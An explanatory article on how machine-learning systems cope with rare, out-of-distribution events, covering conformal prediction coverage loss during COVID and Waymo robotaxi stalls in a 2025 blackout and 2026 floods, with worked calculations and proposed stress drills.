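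The older language tests measured accuracy on the worst group directly. With BERT, group DRO raised that accuracy by 11 points on MultiNLI, where the researchers knew the groups, and CVaR with DORO raised it by about 3 points on CivilComments. None of these experiments involved an event missing from the training data.

### A test before adoption

Engineers can find out whether worst-fraction training helps on their own problem with a fairly simple comparison:

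1. **Tune the baseline equally well.** Give average-loss training the same number of trial runs as the robust method, and let each use its own best regularization and stopping time. Include equal sampling of any known groups. For tabular data, also include boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and were competitive in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues.
2. **Hold back extremes twice.** Use one set of extreme events to choose the settings and stopping time, and a second set only for the final score. Keep all the cases from one event in the same set. When accuracy jumps by 20 points from one pass to the next, choosing the best pass on the final test set mostly rewards luck. With 100 independent test cases and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is already 4 points.
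3. **Check the training record.** If accuracy is near 100% on the training data, increase the regularization before judging the method. If accuracy on extremes swings widely during training, examine the labels of the highest-loss cases.
4. **Repeat with several random seeds.** Suppose worst-group accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. With five seeds for each method, the difference between their means has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a gain of less than about 4 points could be chance.
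5. **Compare the gain with the cost to ordinary accuracy.** On CelebA, CVaR made about 12 more errors per 100 cases overall. If the worst group was the smallest one, at 0.8% of cases, the 12.5-point gain there prevented only about 0.1 errors per 100 cases. The trade would be worthwhile only if an error in that group did roughly 120 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

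## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and falling back safely

When an event lies outside a model's training data, its operators can still limit the harm by watching for unfamiliar inputs, stating a wider range of possible outcomes, handing the decision to a person or a simpler system, or stopping operation. These measures don't improve the model's prediction, and they may also fail in the same event.

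### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

A simple detector measures how far a new case lies from the nearest training cases and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold using ordinary cases that the model didn't train on. If 1% of those exceed it, about 1% of future ordinary cases will cause a false alarm. Engineers can't calculate what share of unforeseen events the detector will catch, because they have no sample of such events.

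When an event is rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an event occurs in one case in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of these events but also raises false alarms on 1% of ordinary cases. In a million cases, it raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. Combining alarms helps when an event affects many places at once. In a fleet of 100 cars with this detector, one false alarm at a time is normal. If false alarms are independent, the chance of ten or more at once is less than one in a million, so ten alarms almost certainly have a common cause.

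A detector that monitors only inputs also misses events that change how inputs relate to outcomes. In March 2020, for example, grocery orders looked normal but the shelves were empty.

### Turning past errors into intervals

Conformal prediction adds a range to each forecast, along with a figure for how often the range will contain the actual value. Suppose a model has forecast electricity demand for 99 days that it didn't train on. Engineers sort the 99 errors by size and find that the 90th smallest is 6 megawatts. If the next forecast is 70 megawatts, they report a range of 64 to 76.

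The range has a 90% chance of containing the true demand if the new day is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 days is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, for $n$ past errors and a target miss rate $m$, the range extends on both sides of the forecast by the $k$-th smallest error, where

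$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-m)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The model can be a poor one and the errors can follow any distribution. A poor model simply gets wider ranges.

The guarantee holds on average over all cases, so a range with 90% coverage could miss every record heatwave. Higher coverage soon requires more past errors than are available. For 99.99% coverage, the formula needs at least 9,999, and with fewer it gives an infinite range.

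Exchangeability fails when conditions are more extreme than any in the records. In the earlier example, the records ended at 35°C. At 45°C, one model continued the straight line to 100 megawatts and another bent to 85. A range based on errors from milder days would be 79 to 91 megawatts for the bent model, which would miss the actual demand if it followed the straight line. Engineers can make the range depend on how far apart several models' predictions are, which would widen it at 45°C, where these two differ by 15 megawatts. This works only if the models extrapolate differently. If they share an error, their predictions will be close together and the range will be narrow and in the wrong place.

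### Coverage during the pandemic

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment that changed conditions for several models at once. The models predicted eight fields in supply-chain records, such as the payment terms of an order. For this kind of task, conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a range. It adds answers to the set, from most to least probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold that engineers set using past cases.

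Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, then used half of the records from February to July 2020 to set the thresholds and the other half as a check. The test records came from after July. The table shows how often the prediction set contained the right answer, averaged over 50 training runs. The target was 90%.

| Field to predict | Possible answers | February–July 2020 | After July 2020 |
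|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The largest drop was 77.1 percentage points. *Conformal Prediction Under Distribution Shift* (January 2026), the first version of the paper, reported it as 86.7. Even the first column of results comes from the pandemic's early months, so calibrating on the start of the crisis did not protect the models later on.

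It is less clear how much of this the pandemic caused. The models for shipping conditions and sales group relied most on the sales document number, an identifier that rarely recurs from one period to the next, so they would be fragile even in normal times. But in a comparison using only data from 2018 and 2019, coverage fell by at most 2 points, which suggests that the passage of time alone wasn't enough to cause the failures. Results also varied widely between training runs. For the shipping point, a minority of runs failed badly, which pulled the mean coverage after July down to 72.7%, while the median was 89.9%.

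The study also shows that detectors can be unreliable. Three standard tests for changed data raised an alarm on all eight tasks, including the one that lost no coverage, and the strength of the alarm was almost unrelated to the size of the damage. The models' own confidence was misleading. It rose after July on the three tasks that failed most severely, so anyone watching for rising uncertainty would have concluded that things were improving.

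Lee proposes checking before deployment what share of a model's total input importance comes from its single most important input. Across 16 tasks, eight from supply-chain data and eight from other datasets, this share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. Lee used the supply-chain tasks to choose a warning threshold of 40%, which he calls exploratory. On the other eight datasets, the threshold caught one of the two large failures and raised no false alarms. The check worked for boosted trees but not reliably for random forests or neural networks.

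### Adjusting the ranges as misses arrive

If only the mix of inputs has changed, engineers can reweight past errors to match the new mix. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) tried this on an experiment about sharing COVID-related headlines and its later replication. Both the ordinary and the reweighted prediction ranges contained the true outcome less often than stated. Reweighting did slightly better, but it could correct only for the difference in participants, and the relation between inputs and outcomes had also changed.

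Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about what has changed. It widens the ranges after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, developed the approach further. In its basic form, the working miss rate $m_t$ changes after every outcome:

$$m_{t+1}=m_t+\gamma\,(m-\text{miss}_t)$$

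Here, $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. Over a long enough period, the share of misses approaches the target $m$ for any sequence of data, because a long run of misses eventually widens the range to include everything.

That guarantee can take effect too late to help. With $m = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, so it takes 12 misses in a row to bring the rate from 0.1 to below zero, where the range includes every outcome. For a daily forecast, that means 12 days, which is longer than many heatwaves. A larger $\gamma$ adjusts the ranges faster but makes them fluctuate more in normal times.

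The wider ranges may also be of little use. In Lee's test, the adaptive method raised coverage on the three worst tasks by 48 to 72 percentage points, but the sets for the sales group then contained 74–89% of the 459 possible answers. Sets this large at least show how uncertain the prediction is, and a person who receives one knows to look elsewhere for an answer, but an automatic system needs a rule for what to do next.

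### Handing over to people: the San Francisco blackout

During the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025, Waymo's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sometimes asked a remote worker for confirmation first. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the worker only gives advice, which the driving software can use or reject.

The requests came in what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike", and the backlog delayed the answers. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Some cars must have stopped more than once, because Waymo had only about 1,000 in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Some accounts misreport the stops as 1,600 stalled cars.

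SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a March 2026 hearing, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. It also says that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo's hotline for first responders, the next fallback, was also slow. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency personnel once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

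Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Some experts told Axios they suspected a loss of mobile service. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, adds that the software may have rejected the advice it received, or that Waymo may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. In January, Waymo repeated its backlog explanation to the state regulator but withheld the number of stalled cars and the timeline as trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

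#### An illustrative queue

A small calculation shows how a backlog like this can form. The numbers are invented because robotaxi companies don't publish the real ones. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help. The assumed ratio of workers to cars is close to Waymo's in February 2026, when about 70 remote workers were on duty for 3,000 cars.

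Suppose 20 workers answer help requests from 1,000 cars, and each request takes one minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once every 100 minutes, independently of the others. That makes ten requests per minute on average, half of what the workers can handle. The chance of more than 20 requests in any given minute is about 0.16%, so cars rarely wait.

Then the power fails in an area with 300 of the cars. Each car drives for two minutes between dark signals and requests confirmation at every one. The workers can still give only 20 answers per minute, so each car gets one every 300/20 = 15 minutes. It spends two of those minutes driving and 13 standing still. At any moment, 20 × 2 = 40 cars are moving and 260 are blocking the road.

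| Situation | Cars stopped at any moment | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 20 workers | about 10 of 1,000 | 1 minute |
| Blackout, 20 workers | 260 of 300 | 13 minutes |
| Blackout, 70 workers | 160 of 300 | 2.3 minutes |
| Blackout, 20 workers, requests at one dark signal in ten | about 14 of 300 | about 1 minute |

There were enough workers to handle independent requests, but not a surge of requests triggered by a single cause. Data from more ordinary days would not have revealed the problem. Even with 50 more workers, more than half of the affected cars would remain stopped. Cutting the number of requests solves the problem with the original staff, but the cars then cross nine out of ten dark signals without confirmation, which is safe only if they rarely needed confirmation.

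The calculation is optimistic because it leaves out requests from the other 700 cars and assumes that a car can leave as soon as it gets an answer. Smith points out that some robotaxis in images from the blackout were blocking others, so the order in which workers free the cars also matters.

### Waymo's changes

Waymo said it had set its confirmation rules out of caution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This corresponds to the last row of the table. By the March hearing, it had also adjusted the driving software, given hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

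These changes address the causes that Waymo named, but outsiders can't judge whether they are enough. At the hearing, the company declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars or say when it would increase its capacity to respond. More decisive driving at dark signals also doesn't help with other events that affect many cars at once, such as an earthquake or a flood.

### Floods in 2026

The flood recall in spring 2026 concerned cars that detected a hazard but failed to stop. On faster roads, a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be impassable, according to the recall documents quoted by ABC7 News. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall on May 11, Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy. On May 20, another empty car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo halted service there and in three Texas cities, having already paused service in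 San Antonio, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

In November, Waymo's cars in San Francisco had the opposite problem and stopped in traffic. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that during heavy rain on November 18, one stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Other drivers had to steer around it into deeper water, the San Francisco Chronicle reported. On Fell Street, remote staff took half an hour to move a stopped car into the right lane, according to a Chronicle interview with its passenger quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

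CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reported that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during the storm on Nov. 18, 2026. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) in The Machine Record, an incident register. But cars were already stuck when the pause began at about 11 a.m.

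Five days later, at 4 a.m. on November 23, Waymo paused Bay Area service before the weather arrived because forecasts called for severe storms and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

### When stopping is unsafe

The public record doesn't show whether the changes after the recall made the cars stop more readily in November. But making a car stop more readily for water reduces the risk that it drives into a flood and raises the risk that it blocks a usable lane.

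Let $p$ be the probability that continuing causes a crash, $H$ the harm of the crash and $S$ the harm of stopping. Stopping does less expected harm when $pH > S$. If a crash does 1,000 units of harm and a stopped car does 1, the car should stop when the risk of a crash is above 0.1%. If the car would block the last open lane to a hospital, stopping might do 100 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 10%. A fixed threshold in each car can't reflect this, because $S$ depends on where the car is and how many others have already stopped.

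When an automated car can't continue driving, it should reach a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Companies told the senator's office that when their cars lose contact with remote staff, they typically reach this state by pulling off to the side of the road. This assumes that a car can pull over without advice from those staff. Smith wants SAE J3016, the industry's standard for automated driving, to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In Smith's view, a car that simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver wouldn't should arguably have a lower automation rating.

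Some systems have to keep running even in unprecedented conditions. An electricity company, for example, still needs a demand forecast for tomorrow. It can switch to a simpler model or keep more power plants in reserve, but a simpler or more familiar fallback isn't necessarily better in extreme conditions. In the 2022 station tests by Wessel and colleagues, a weather service that switched from its AI ensemble to the physical one whenever record heat looked likely would have received worse forecasts.

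### Stress-testing the fallback

Suppose a detector catches a share $d$ of dangerous events. If harm follows with probability $h_1$ when it misses one and $h_2$ when the fallback takes over, the overall probability of harm in an event is

$$(1-d)\,h_1+d\,h_2$$

If a detector sends a fraction $d$ of unfamiliar cases to a fallback, and the chance of harm is $h_1$ in a missed case and $h_2$ in a detected one, the overall chance of harm is $(1-d)h_1 + d h_2$. With $d$ = 95%, $h_1$ = 50% and $h_2$ = 1%, this is 3.5%. If overload raises $h_2$ to 30%, the overall chance rises to 31%, although the detector works as well as before. A safety claim therefore needs a value of $h_2$ measured in the event's own conditions and under its full load. For an unforeseen event, $d$ is unknown too, so the formula gives no guarantee.

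Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its testing facilities and invite city officials. The failures so far suggest what such drills should include:

1. **Trigger every fallback at once.** Engineers can send thousands of simulated requests to the real staff through the real queue, which tests something that a driving simulator for a single car leaves out.
2. **Cut the connections.** A blackout can disable mobile networks along with traffic signals. Each car should be able to clear the lane without any outside help.
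3. **Give wrong advice.** Companies say their software would reject a dangerous instruction. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker, according to the senator's office.
4. **Time the recovery.** The drill should measure how long it takes to reach a person on the hotline and to remove a dead car, with tow trucks and emergency crews as busy as they would be in a disaster.
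5. **Rehearse the decision to pause.** The company needs to fix in advance the backlog, water level or forecast at which it withdraws the fleet, and check that the cars can get off the streets before conditions become impassable.

Withdrawing early protects best, since a car parked on high ground can't drive into a flood or block an ambulance. Waymo had already done this on Christmas Day 2025, pausing service after a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. But early withdrawal requires a warning, and the substation fire five days earlier came without one, so the cars had to rely on their existing fallback for the first hours.
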